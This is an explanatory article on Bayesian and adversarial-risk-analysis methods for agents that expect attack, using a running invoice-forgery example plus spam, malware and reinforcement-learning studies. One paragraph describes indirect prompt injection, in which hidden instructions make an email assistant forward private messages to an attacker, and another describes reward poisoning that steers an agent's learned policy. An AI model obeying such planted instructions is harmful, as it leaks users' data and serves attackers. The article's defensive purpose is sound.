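# Bayesian and risk-aware design of agents that expect to be attacked

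## What it means for an agent to plan for attack

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A spam filter is a simple agent, and a software assistant that reads email and pays invoices is a more complex one. An agent plans for attack when it takes into account, in choosing its actions, that someone may be trying to mislead or harm it. For example, it may estimate the probability that an invoice is forged, or give extra weight to the outcomes in which it is. The methods come from Bayesian statistics, game theory, risk analysis and computer security. Their uses range from fraud detection and counterterrorism planning to assistants that run on large language models.

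Most learning systems ignore attackers, but an agent that plans for attack includes their likely behavior in its calculations from the start. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that data-mining algorithms almost always assume that the source of the data does not react to the algorithm. Spam was an early case where this assumption failed. Spammers added innocent words to their messages and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation, and when engineers adjusted the filters, the spammers found new tricks. The only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding the filters by hand.

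### The decision model

An agent's decision model represents the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the consequences of each action and how good each outcome is. Utility is the number that expresses how good an outcome is. It is usually called reward when the agent collects it step by step.

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for a series of choices in which each affects the next. At each step the agent sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It either knows the probabilities of these moves or learns them. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for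 less. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds such a policy by trial and error.

An assistant that opens an email does not see who really sent it, which is the part of the state that matters most. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a POMDP by seven parts: the states, the actions, the observations, the transition probabilities, the rewards, the probability of each observation given the last action and the resulting state, and the starting state probabilities. Since the agent sees only observations, it keeps a belief, which is its current set of probabilities over whatever it cannot observe. For an agent that plans for attack, this includes whether an attack is under way.

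Bayes' rule fixes how the belief should change with evidence:

P(forgery | evidence) = P(evidence | forgery) × P(forgery) / P(evidence)

The agent then uses its belief to choose the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems which coordinate language models and tools should decide this way, even if the language model itself does not, because a model can be nearly certain of its next word while the system is still quite unsure of the fact the decision depends on. They would therefore keep the belief in a separate controller, which makes another tool call only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost.

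### The payment example

Suppose an agent receives an instruction to pay a supplier. It can pay at once, verify the instruction first (for example, by calling the supplier) or ignore the instruction. The figures below are illustrative, and we will use the same example for every method.

| Action | Value if genuine | Value if a forgery | Expected value at a 2% chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
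| Act | 10 | −100 | 7.8 |
| Verify first | 7 | −3 | 6.8 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the message is forged with probability p, acting is worth 10 − 110p and verifying is worth 7 − 10p. Acting is the best choice when p is below 3%, verifying is best between 3% and 70%, and ignoring the message is best above 70%. The agent only needs to know which of these ranges p falls in. At a fixed 2% it should act, but 2% is so close to 3% that a small error in the estimate can change the decision.

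Evidence can raise the probability of forgery enough that verifying becomes better than paying. Suppose the message names a new bank account, as half of all forgeries do but only 5% of genuine instructions. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of forgery from 2% to about 17%. At that probability, paying is worth about −8.6 and verifying about 5.3, so the agent should verify by telephone. If the account is the usual one, the probability falls to about 1% and the agent should pay. Checking the account number before deciding raises the average value from 7.8 to about 8.6, so the agent should do it whenever it costs less than 0.8.

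### Threat models

All these calculations depend on assumptions about the forger. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups attackers' goals into three: making a system unavailable, making it produce the wrong output, and extracting private information. It also sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between.

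An adaptive attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. Researchers disagree about how realistic such an attacker is. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that almost nobody outside an organisation has perfect knowledge of its system, but they accept that an attacker who moves second has time to watch the system and learn about it. Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption of perfect knowledge (the white-box assumption) as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

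In the payment example, a plausible threat model is a forger who wants money sent to a particular account. The forger knows the supplier's name and what its invoices look like, and can send email, but cannot alter the bank's records or answer the supplier's telephone. Verification helps the agent only because of these limits on the forger.

### What an attacker can reach

Wu and colleagues count five targets for attacks on a reinforcement-learning agent: its environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. Agents that work with others or use software tools give attackers more targets.

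The most familiar attacks alter what the agent observes. In one demonstration by Rios Insua and colleagues, a simple neural network recognised 99% of handwritten digits, but only 62% after small changes to the images that a person would hardly notice. That attack requires exact knowledge of the network, but cruder attacks can work with much less. When spammers added a single word common in legitimate mail, the share of spam that a standard filter missed rose from 19% to 50% on average, though with wide variation between repetitions. The rate of false alarms stayed the same, since spammers have no reason to alter legitimate mail. In a task with many steps, the damage can also build up, because one misreading leads the agent into states where it makes further mistakes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this build-up as a difference from ordinary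 classification. It also separates attacks on what the agent sees from attacks on the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

Attacks on rewards and training data happen while the agent is still learning. Security researchers call this "poisoning" and use "evasion" for tampering with inputs during operation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews work in which an attacker makes the agent learn a policy of the attacker's choosing by altering the reward signal. In problems small enough for the agent to list every state in a table, the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. The paper also covers attacks that alter the agent's actions before they reach the environment, and attacks that steal or rewrite the policy's parameters.

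An attacker can target the other agents in a system and sometimes use them to carry out the attack. In a zero-sum game, a player with a policy designed to beat a well-trained opponent can do so easily. Cooperating agents can be attacked through the messages they send one another. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) compares several ways of corrupting those messages and finds that the most effective one depends on the task and on how often the attacker strikes. Some attacks only delayed the team's success, and a few improved its results by pushing the team out of a mediocre strategy it had settled on.

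Tool outputs matter most for language-model agents. Such an agent reads web pages, documents and emails, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker who controls a web page can therefore plant instructions in it, which is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward private messages to an attacker or send copies of the malicious email to the user's contacts. For the payment agent, a successful injection is worse than a forged invoice because it can replace the agent's calculation, including its estimate of the probability of forgery, rather than only feeding false evidence into a sound calculation.

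### Why an attacker differs from bad luck

A designer can treat a hazard as noise, and estimate how often it happens, when the hazard does not respond to the agent. *Intelligent adversary risk analysis* (2010), which models the risk of bioterrorism, grants that probabilistic methods have worked well for natural and engineering hazards, but argues that terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's weak points and adapt. Dalvi and colleagues make the same distinction in machine learning, where methods for "concept drift" allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

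An agent that treats attacks as chance events uses a fixed probability p(a) for each attack a, but an agent facing an attacker needs p(a | d), the probability of the attack given the agent's own policy d. The expected utility of that policy is the sum over attacks of p(a | d) × u(d, a).

In the payment example, suppose word gets round that the agent pays at once, and forgeries rise to 5% of all instructions, while routine verification would discourage forgers and bring the share down to 1%. Paying at once is then worth 4.5 and verifying 6.9, so the agent should verify, even though today's 2% is below the threshold. Suppose it does so for a year, and a new manager then sees in the records that only 1% of instructions are forged. If that share were fixed, paying at once would be worth 8.9 against 6.9 for verifying, so the manager abolishes the telephone calls. But the share was that low because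 the agent was verifying, so forgeries rise again once the calls stop.

Evidence becomes less reliable in the same way. Once forgers learn that a new account number arouses suspicion, they will look for a way to avoid showing one, perhaps by first persuading the supplier's clerk to update the file. Rios Insua and colleagues give a similar example from fraud detection, in which criminals who learn that large transactions attract attention switch to several small ones.

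*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides an agent's uncertainty about an attacker into aleatory uncertainty (how things turn out once both sides have chosen), epistemic uncertainty (the opponent's aims, beliefs and resources) and concept uncertainty (how the opponent makes decisions). For example, a forger may calculate the best reply to the agent's policy, or may simply send the same email to ten thousand companies. Conventional risk analysis deals with aleatory uncertainty, while the other two kinds arise only because there is an opponent.

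### Origins

Game theory is the older way of reasoning about an opponent who responds. In a Nash equilibrium, its central concept, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the concept's early form, each player had to know the others' preferences. John Harsanyi removed that requirement in three articles of 1967 and 1968, overcoming a difficulty that game theorists had regarded as insurmountable, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*. He treated each player as one of several "types", each consisting of possible preferences and probabilities about the other players' types, as Econlib explains. The players still had to share a common prior, a starting distribution over types that everybody knows. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) worked out what follows if each player holds personal probabilities instead, and gave up the usual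 equilibrium concepts. Harsanyi objected, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that this discards the valuable information that the players are rational and expect one another to be.

Dalvi and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2004. In their game, an adversary loses utility for every feature it changes, and gives up when the loss exceeds the gain from fooling the classifier. Computing a full equilibrium was intractable, so they computed only the adversary's best attack on an ordinary classifier and the classifier's best reply. They assumed that each side knows all the other's parameters, but conceded that this is unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to attack it. Rios Insua, Rios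 and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, combined game theory with statistical risk analysis, with counterterrorism and corporate competition in mind. An analyst using adversarial risk analysis (ARA) advises only one side, and predicts what the other will do by simulating its decision, treating its goals and beliefs as uncertain.

### The competing views

Supporters of adversarial risk analysis (ARA) hold that a defender should predict the attacker as well as the available information allows and then maximise expected utility. In a related approach, the agent starts with probabilities for several attacker types and updates them during the task as it observes how each party behaves. Advocates of worst-case planning distrust any probability that an opponent can influence, so they choose the action with the best worst-case result across all the attacks they allow for. Intermediate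 methods keep probabilities but give more weight to bad outcomes, either by averaging over the worst few per cent of cases or by considering a whole set of distributions without choosing among them. Others would limit what any attack can achieve instead of estimating the attacker, for instance by preventing a payment agent from sending money to an account that no human has approved.

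## Predicting an attack by modelling the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) estimates p(a | d), the probability of each attack a against defence d. It solves the attacker's decision problem many times, each time with a different guess at what the attacker wants and believes, and counts how often each attack is the attacker's best choice. The agent then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility under these probabilities.

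### The case against equilibrium analysis

Game theory offers another way to predict the attacker. Let ψ_D(d, a) be the defender's expected utility when the defender chooses d and the attacker chooses a, and let ψ_A(d, a) be the attacker's. The choices d* and a* form a Nash equilibrium if

ψ_D(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_D(d, a*) for every defence d, and

ψ_A(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_A(d*, a) for every attack a.

To check the second condition, the defender has to know ψ_A, which depends on the attacker's goals and the attacker's estimates of what will happen. Standard game theory assumes that such information is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it about the other and knows that the other knows it. This is a strange assumption here because attackers try to conceal what they want and know.

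Harsanyi's types relax this assumption, but the players must still share a prior. Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider even this unrealistic, because a government and a terrorist group would have to disclose their true beliefs about each other before anyone could compute the equilibrium. The shared prior also means specifying more probability distributions. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a basic simultaneous game with n players requires n × (n − 1) distributions in Bayesian game theory but only n − 1 in ARA, because ARA advises a single player. With five players, that is 20 instead of 4.

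Banks and colleagues add that a game can have more than one equilibrium, and the two sides may each play towards a different one. People in experiments also often do not behave as the theory predicts. Equilibrium analysis tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes an opponent who will do as much damage as possible, and many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating. They concede that none of these points is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

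ARA also addresses Harsanyi's objection that personal probabilities ignore the information that the other side is rational. An ARA analyst normally forecasts the attack by assuming that the attacker maximises expected utility. The analyst gives up only the claim to know the attacker's utilities and probabilities exactly.

### Simulating the attacker

The analysis begins with a two-agent influence diagram, in which squares stand for decisions, circles for uncertain events and hexagons for utilities. An arrow into a square means that whoever makes that decision already knows the outcome of the decision or event the arrow comes from. In the payment example, the diagram has a square for the agent's policy, a square for the forger's choice, a circle for whether the money reaches the wrong account, and a hexagon for each side's utility. An arrow from the agent's square to the forger's means that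 the forger has found out how the agent behaves.

Rios Insua and colleagues build this diagram from the threat model. The attacker's goals determine its utility, its knowledge determines which arrows lead into its decision, and its capabilities determine which parts of the defender's problem the attack can change. They match three basic diagrams to the three levels of knowledge. The white-box diagram has an arrow from the defender's decision to the attacker's, and the black-box diagram has none. The gray-box diagram keeps the arrow but adds information that only the defender sees.

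Next, the agent expresses its uncertainty about the attacker as probability distributions, one over the attacker's utility function and one over the attacker's estimates of what each attack would achieve. It draws K samples from these distributions. In sample k the attacker has a definite utility function u_A^k and definite estimates p_A^k, so the attacker's problem has an ordinary solution. Against defence d, the best attack is the one that maximises

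Σ_s u_A^k(a, s) × p_A^k(s | d, a),

where s runs over the possible outcomes. Call this attack a_k(d). The forecast is the share of samples in which each attack wins:

p(a | d) ≈ (number of samples in which a_k(d) = a) / K.

Finally, the agent chooses the defence d that maximises its own expected utility,

Σ_a p(a | d) × Σ_s u_D(d, s) × p_D(s | d, a).

If the attacker cannot see the defence, each sample must also include the attacker's guess about it. A later section discusses the regress this starts, in which each side tries to predict the other's predictions.

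An attacker who maximises expected utility takes the best option every time, even if the second best is nearly as good. In ARA the attacker's choice is uncertain only because the defender does not know which option the attacker considers best. Rios and Rios Insua therefore reject Paté-Cornell and Guikema's seemingly simpler proposal, which is to estimate the attacker's expected utilities once and make each attack's probability proportional to them.

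The three kinds of uncertainty enter the formulas in different places. Uncertainty about outcomes, such as the chance that the bank will stop a suspicious transfer, is in p_D(s | d, a). Uncertainty about the attacker's judgements is in the distributions from which the agent samples. Uncertainty about how the attacker reasons concerns the maximisation step, since a real attacker may follow some other rule. Banks and colleagues handle this last kind with a mixture of rules. For example, a defender might assign probability one third each to an attacker who seeks an equilibrium, one who does not think strategically, and one who plays the best reply to a non-strategic defender. Each sample then begins by drawing one of these rules.

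ARA's disagreement with game theory matters less when the attacker sees the defence before choosing. Banks and colleagues show that the ARA solution then matches that of Harsanyi's Bayesian game. Each sampled attacker corresponds to one of Harsanyi's types, and the sampling distribution corresponds to the prior over types. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's beliefs because it has already seen the defence. ARA adds a practical way to construct the types and their probabilities, which Harsanyi's theory assumes are given. When the two sides choose at the same time, the solutions can differ.

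### Forecasting forged payments

In the payment example, the agent would simulate forgers. One might value a successful fraud at 50, need effort worth 20 to prepare a convincing invoice, and expect a 60% chance of success against an agent that pays at once. Forging is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 20 = 10, so this forger goes ahead. If the agent verifies and the forger expects only a 5% chance of success, forging is worth 0.05 × 50 − 20 = −17.5, so the forger doesn't try. Another simulated forger sends the same email to thousands of companies with almost no effort, and will do so whatever the agent's policy is.

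Suppose the simulation implies that forgeries would rise to 10% of all instructions if attackers knew the agent acted without verifying them, but would stay at 2% if it verified them.

| Policy | Forecast share of forgeries | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10% | −1 |
| Verify first | 2% | 6.8 |
| Ignore | any | 0 |

Acting, which looked best at a fixed 2%, is now the worst of the three.

The forecast does not have to be very accurate here. Acting beats verifying only if the forgery rate against an agent that acts stays below about 2.9%, so the agent should still verify even if the true rate is just under a third of the forecast 10%. But the argument depends on forgers learning the policy. If they cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one, verification still catches forgeries but no longer discourages them.

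### Air marshals and convoys

Rios and Rios Insua work through a larger example, in which the US Department of Homeland Security decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. Terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what the department has chosen. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. With marshals, the department's utility is 80 if no hijacking succeeds and 0 if one does. Without them, the utilities rise to 100 and 10 because marshals cost money.

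The department thinks it faces one of two classes of attacker. The first, with probability 0.8, can analyse the department's decision, so the simulation includes a model of that analysis. The department does not know how the second class would reason about its choice, so it assumes that these attackers put the probability of marshals at around 75%. In 10,000 samples, the first class attacked 84% of the time and the second 39%, which gives an overall attack probability of 0.75. Using marshals then has an expected utility of 74.0, compared with 45.9 without them.

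With these utilities, the marshals are worth having whenever the probability of an attempt exceeds about 31%. The department would therefore make the same choice even if it were certain of facing the second, more hesitant class. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how the method works but doesn't test it.

*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies ARA to a convoy finding its way through a city during an insurgency. The convoy does not know the payoffs and costs of the roads, and an opponent of unknown type can make the convoy's choices worse. In a designed experiment that varied four factors, the convoy did better when it used ARA. The paper considers only a simple version of the problem, in which the opponent knows all the payoffs and costs.

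### Spam filters that expect tampering

The most thorough early test of ARA in machine learning concerns spam. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) starts from the game between filter and spammer that Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004, but drops the assumption that each player knows the other's parameters.

An ordinary filter asks how likely the message in front of it would be if it were spam, and how likely if it were legitimate. The ARA filter also considers which messages the spammer might have started from. Let x′ be the message that arrives and x a possible original. The filter replaces the probability of seeing x′ from a spammer with

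Σ_x p(spammer turns x into x′ | x is spam) × p(x | spam).

It gets the first factor by simulating the spammer and the second from untampered training mail. The probability of x′ among legitimate messages does not change.

In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, and a message arrives containing the words "pills" and "minutes". Both words appear in 0.1% of unaltered spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, so an ordinary filter puts the probability of spam at 20% and lets the message through. But 5% of unaltered spam contains "pills" alone, and the simulation predicts that a spammer with such a message would add "minutes" 30% of the time. These altered messages make up 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% of spam, and counting them alone raises the probability of spam to about 79%.

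The same reasoning can also clear a legitimate message. Suppose "pills" alone appears in 0.3% of legitimate mail. An ordinary filter would assign such a message a 94% probability of being spam. But if spammers leave only one message in twenty unaltered, a spammer would probably have disguised it, so the probability falls to about 45%.

Naveiro and colleagues ran the experiment on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded which of 54 words each email contained. They trained on three quarters of the emails and tested on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. The simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message. It gained 5 units of utility if a message got through, lost 5 if the message was blocked, and lost 0.5 for adding a word. The spammer knew the true probability that the filter would block any given message. The filter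 was not given exact values for any of these quantities and used distributions around them.

The baseline was naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats each word as independent evidence. Its accuracy was 0.886 on clean mail and 0.761 under attack. The ARA filter's accuracy under attack was 0.919, higher than that of naive Bayes on clean mail. It missed 17.7% of spam, slightly less than naive Bayes missed on clean mail, and blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. The published tables say naive Bayes blocked legitimate mail at a rate of 0.680, which is impossible given the reported accuracies. A rate of about 0.068 would fit them.

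Naveiro and colleagues then let the spammer add two words, and included two more collections of email.

| Emails | Words added | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, ARA | Spam missed, naive Bayes | Spam missed, ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1 | 0.761 | 0.919 | 50.0% | 17.7% |
| Spambase | 2 | 0.724 | 0.904 | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 2 | 0.534 | 0.824 | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 2 | 0.800 | 0.958 | 100% | 5.7% |

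On two of the collections, adding two words was enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. The ARA filter did much better, but it still blocked about one legitimate message in eight on Enron-Spam.

The filter can do better on attacked mail than naive Bayes does on clean mail because the attack itself helps it recognise legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues point out that adding a word takes so little effort that the simulated spammer almost always does it. A suspicious message with no sign of tampering is therefore probably legitimate, which removes many false alarms. If spammers stopped adding words, however, the filter could mistake their unaltered messages for legitimate mail. The figure of 0.919 comes from attacked mail only, so it doesn't show how well the filter would perform in that case.

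The main experiment also favoured the filter, because its distributions were centred on the spammer's true values. In a second set of tests, Naveiro and colleagues varied the spammer's belief about the chance of being blocked, so that the filter's assumption was wrong by different amounts. They compared ARA with a game-theoretic filter that treated its assumption as exact. The two did about equally well when the assumption was nearly right, although an ARA filter that allowed for too much uncertainty did worse. ARA did better when the assumption was badly wrong, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87 throughout. These tests support the claim that admitting uncertainty about the attacker makes a defence more robust, but only for errors about the spammer's beliefs, because the filter's model always correctly specified that the attack would consist of adding a word.

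That restriction also keeps the calculation manageable. With n words and no limit on the changes, there are 2ⁿ ways to alter a message, and the filter has to run a simulation for each possible original. To save time, Naveiro and colleagues considered only a random half of the possible originals, which made the filter about twice as fast in the median case and reduced accuracy from 0.919 to 0.905. With a tenth of them, accuracy fell to 0.841. When the number of samples is small, the simulated attacker may never choose a particular attack, which then gets a probability of zero and leaves the filter with no defence against it. To prevent this, they suggest adding one to the count of every attack.

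### Working back to the original input

The spam filter needs a classifier that models how likely each message is within each class, which most modern neural networks do not do, and it distinguishes only two classes. In *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2024) remove both limits by treating the observed input x′ as evidence about an unseen original x and classifying the original.

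The attacker's exact change to the input is unknown, so the classifier cannot simply undo it. It draws several plausible originals x₁, …, x_N from p(x | x′), applies the ordinary classifier to each and averages the resulting class probabilities. It then chooses the label with the highest expected utility.

The difficult step is to draw from p(x | x′), because a model of the attacker runs in the other direction, from original to altered input. Gallego and colleagues solve this by trial and error, using a technique called approximate Bayesian computation:

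1. Draw an input x from a model of clean data, and draw a class for it.
2. If the attacker has no reason to disguise that class, leave x as it is. Otherwise, sample the attacker's utilities and beliefs and compute the alteration that this attacker would choose.
3. Compare the result with the input x′ that actually arrived. Keep x if the two match closely enough, and discard it if they do not.

The share of each original among those kept is proportional to how common it is in clean data multiplied by how likely the attacker is to turn it into x′. By Bayes' rule, these shares give the distribution the classifier needs, which is the probability of each original given x′.

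A 2020 preprint of the paper tests the method on malware detection, sorting programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software using 76 yes-or-no features. An ordinary classifier was right 68% of the time on unaltered programs and 52% of the time when the attacker could change one feature. With the ARA defence, it was right 66% of the time under attack. Gallego and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, which assumed that every program one change away from the observed one was equally likely to be the original. It scored 52%, the same as with no defence. The benefit therefore came from modelling which changes the attacker would want to make. As in the spam experiment, the defender's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values.

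### Moving the work into training

The trial-and-error method fails with images because a simulated alteration almost never matches the observed picture closely. Even for malware, the classifier had to limit the comparison to the 12 most informative features. For large neural networks, Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate the attacks during training, when they can generate altered inputs from originals and don't have to infer the originals from altered inputs.

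For each training image x with label y, they generate an attacked version x′ and adjust the network to increase

log p(y | x) + log p(y | x′) − |f(x) − f(x′)| − |log p(x) − log p(x′)|.

The first two terms reward the correct label on both images. The third penalises differences between f(x) and f(x′), the scores the network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. The fourth penalises the network for treating one image as more probable than the other. After this training, it should matter little whether an incoming image is an original or an altered copy, so the network can classify each image directly. The attack model adds no running time after training.

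Ordinary adversarial training also uses attacked examples, but it typically computes them with one fixed attack and full knowledge of the network. The ARA version adds two kinds of uncertainty. The defender does not know the attacker's exact method, so the simulated attacks include random noise and vary in step size and number of steps. The attacker may not know the exact network, so the simulation attacks several versions of the network with different plausible parameters.

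Gallego and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small two-layer network. Under two well-known attacks, the ARA-trained network kept more of its accuracy than an undefended network or one with ordinary adversarial training. They also measured the average gap between the log-probabilities that a network assigned to original and attacked images, which the fourth term is meant to shrink. This gap was 2.204 without a defence, 1.763 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.070 with the ARA version. The test attacks and the simulated attacks in training all followed the network's gradients, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who use a different approach.

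### Computing larger problems

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) requires a lot of computation because it contains one optimisation inside another. The agent has to solve the attacker's problem thousands of times to forecast the attack, and then search for its own best defence. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, knew of no algorithm that worked across a broad range of ARA models, and proposed a simulation method for problems with a large but finite number of possible decisions.

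Another line of work turns the search for the best defence into a sampling problem. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) applied this idea to games in which the attacker moves after the defender. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, extended it to simultaneous choices, continuous decisions and several stages. They define an artificial probability distribution over defences, attacks and outcomes:

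π(d, a, s) ∝ u_D(d, s) × p_D(s | d, a) × p_D(a).

Summing this distribution over all attacks and outcomes gives each defence a probability proportional to its expected utility, so the best defence is the most probable one. A computer can draw samples from the distribution and see which defence appears most often, without first calculating the expected utility of every defence. The same method solves the attacker's problem for each sampled set of goals and beliefs.

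The method requires positive utilities, which the designer can ensure by adding a constant to all of them. In the payment example, adding 101 changes the values of acting, verifying and ignoring to 100, 107.8 and 101. A sampler would then choose verifying about 35% of the time, ignoring about 33% and acting about 32%, so it would need many samples to identify the best option reliably.

Camacho and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best ARA defence as the number of samples grows, if the utilities and outcome probabilities are positive and continuous and the sets of possible decisions are closed and bounded. They describe it as the first general way to solve influence diagrams with more than one decision-maker, a problem Ross Shachter posed in 1986. Their example is a disinformation war. The same structure covers reinforcement learning under attack, where a "threatened" MDP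 includes a forecast of the opponent's next action at every step. The method assumes a single attacker who does not expect the defender to think strategically.

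## Learning during the task who is hostile

An agent that deals with the same parties repeatedly can learn from how they behave. Suppose the payment agent gets its requests from a purchasing assistant, another piece of software, and gives a 2% probability to the hypothesis that an attacker has hijacked it. A hijacked assistant would name a new bank account in half of its requests, all of them fraudulent, while a loyal one does so in 5% of its requests, all of them genuine. These are the same figures as for forged messages, so a first request with a new account again raises the probability from 2% to 17%. A second raises it to 67% and a third to 95%. With the values used so far, the agent should verify the first two requests and ignore the third. (These figures leave out what the agent would learn from the telephone calls.)

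### A decision process with an opponent in it

Q-learning is a standard way for an agent to learn from repeated experience. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After each step it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The method works well when an action has stable consequences, but badly against an opponent who adapts, because the table averages over behaviour the opponent has abandoned.

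Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, proposed the threatened MDP as a remedy. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a set of actions b that the opponent can take, and the agent's belief p_A(b | s) about which of them the opponent will choose in state s. Rewards and transitions now depend on both sides' actions. The update becomes

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Σ_b′ p_A(b′ | s′) Q(s′, a′, b′) ]

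The table now has an entry for each pair of actions. The sum gives the value of the agent's next action a′, averaged over what the opponent may do, and the maximum picks the best such action. To choose its current action, the agent computes the same kind of average, Σ_b p_A(b | s) Q(s, a, b), for each action a. It usually takes the action with the highest result, and occasionally a random one to explore.

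In the payment example, suppose the agent has just earned 7 by verifying a genuine request and thinks the next one has a 10% chance of being a forgery. If the table entries for the next state equal the values used so far, paying is worth −1 and verifying is worth 6, so the next state is worth 6. With γ = 0.9, the bracketed term is 7 + 0.9 × 6 = 12.4. If the old entry was 5 and α is 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 12.4 = 5.74.

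This arrangement separates what happens when the agent pays a forged invoice from how often forgeries arrive. When forgers change their habits, the agent only has to revise the forecast p_A and can keep what it has learned about consequences.

*Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) developed the framework further and proved that the update converges, but only for an opponent whose policy never changes. A real attacker also learns, so the quality of the defence depends on how well the agent updates its forecast.

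The framework also assumes that the agent sees the opponent's action and reward after each round. Gallego and colleagues defend this by noting that intrusion logs and forensic traces routinely reveal what attackers did and what damage they caused, if only afterwards. The payment agent could plausibly learn the opponent's action, since it will eventually hear from the supplier that an invoice was false, but it is less likely to find out what the forger gained or spent.

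### Three ways to predict the opponent

The simplest way to forecast an opponent's next action is to count its past actions. The agent starts with an imaginary count for each possible action, which expresses its prior belief, and adds one to an action's count each time it observes that action. If the payment agent starts with 98 genuine requests and 2 forgeries, and then finds 5 forgeries among 20 requests, it forecasts a forgery with probability 7/120, or about 6%. If the opponent's behavior changes over time, the agent can multiply all the old counts by a factor λ below 1 before adding each new observation. With λ = 0.8, the forecast depends mainly on about the last 1/(1 − λ) = 5 observations.

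Counting treats the opponent as someone who does not think about the agent. Level-k reasoning drops that assumption. A level-0 player does not reason about the other side, a level-1 player assumes that it faces a level-0 player, a level-2 player assumes that it faces a level-1 player, and so on. A level-2 agent keeps two tables, its own and an estimate of its opponent's. After each round it does three things:

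1. It updates the opponent's table, using the reward the opponent received and the opponent's presumed forecast of the agent.
2. It works out from that table what the opponent will probably do next.
3. It uses this prediction as p_A when it updates its own table.

The hierarchy limits how deeply agents predict each other's predictions by stopping at a chosen level. Its running time and memory grow only linearly with the number of levels, and in one experiment a level-2 agent took about 1.6 times as long as an ordinary Q-learner. Models that place no limit on the depth of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs are intractable for all but toy problems.

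The agent rarely knows how deeply its opponent reasons, so it can also keep several opponent models and weight them. After each round it adds one to the count of every model that predicted the opponent's move, and each model's weight is its share of the total count. This is more cautious than using Bayes' rule and assuming that the opponent has one fixed type. If one model predicts correctly 90% of the time and another 50%, their weights settle at about 64% and 36%, whereas Bayes' rule would keep shifting probability towards the better model.

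### Experiments in small games

The 2018 experiments used classic two-player games, repeated many times. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Two ordinary Q-learners wavered between joint cooperation and joint defection. When one of them predicted the other's moves by counting its past moves, both soon settled on cooperation. The predicting agent became predictable itself, so its opponent in effect faced a stable environment and could also learn.

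Counting moves fails if it ignores what the opponent responds to. Gallego and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. An agent that counted moves without remembering the previous round never learned to cooperate, so tit-for-tat defected too. The agent learned to cooperate when it was given a memory of one round.

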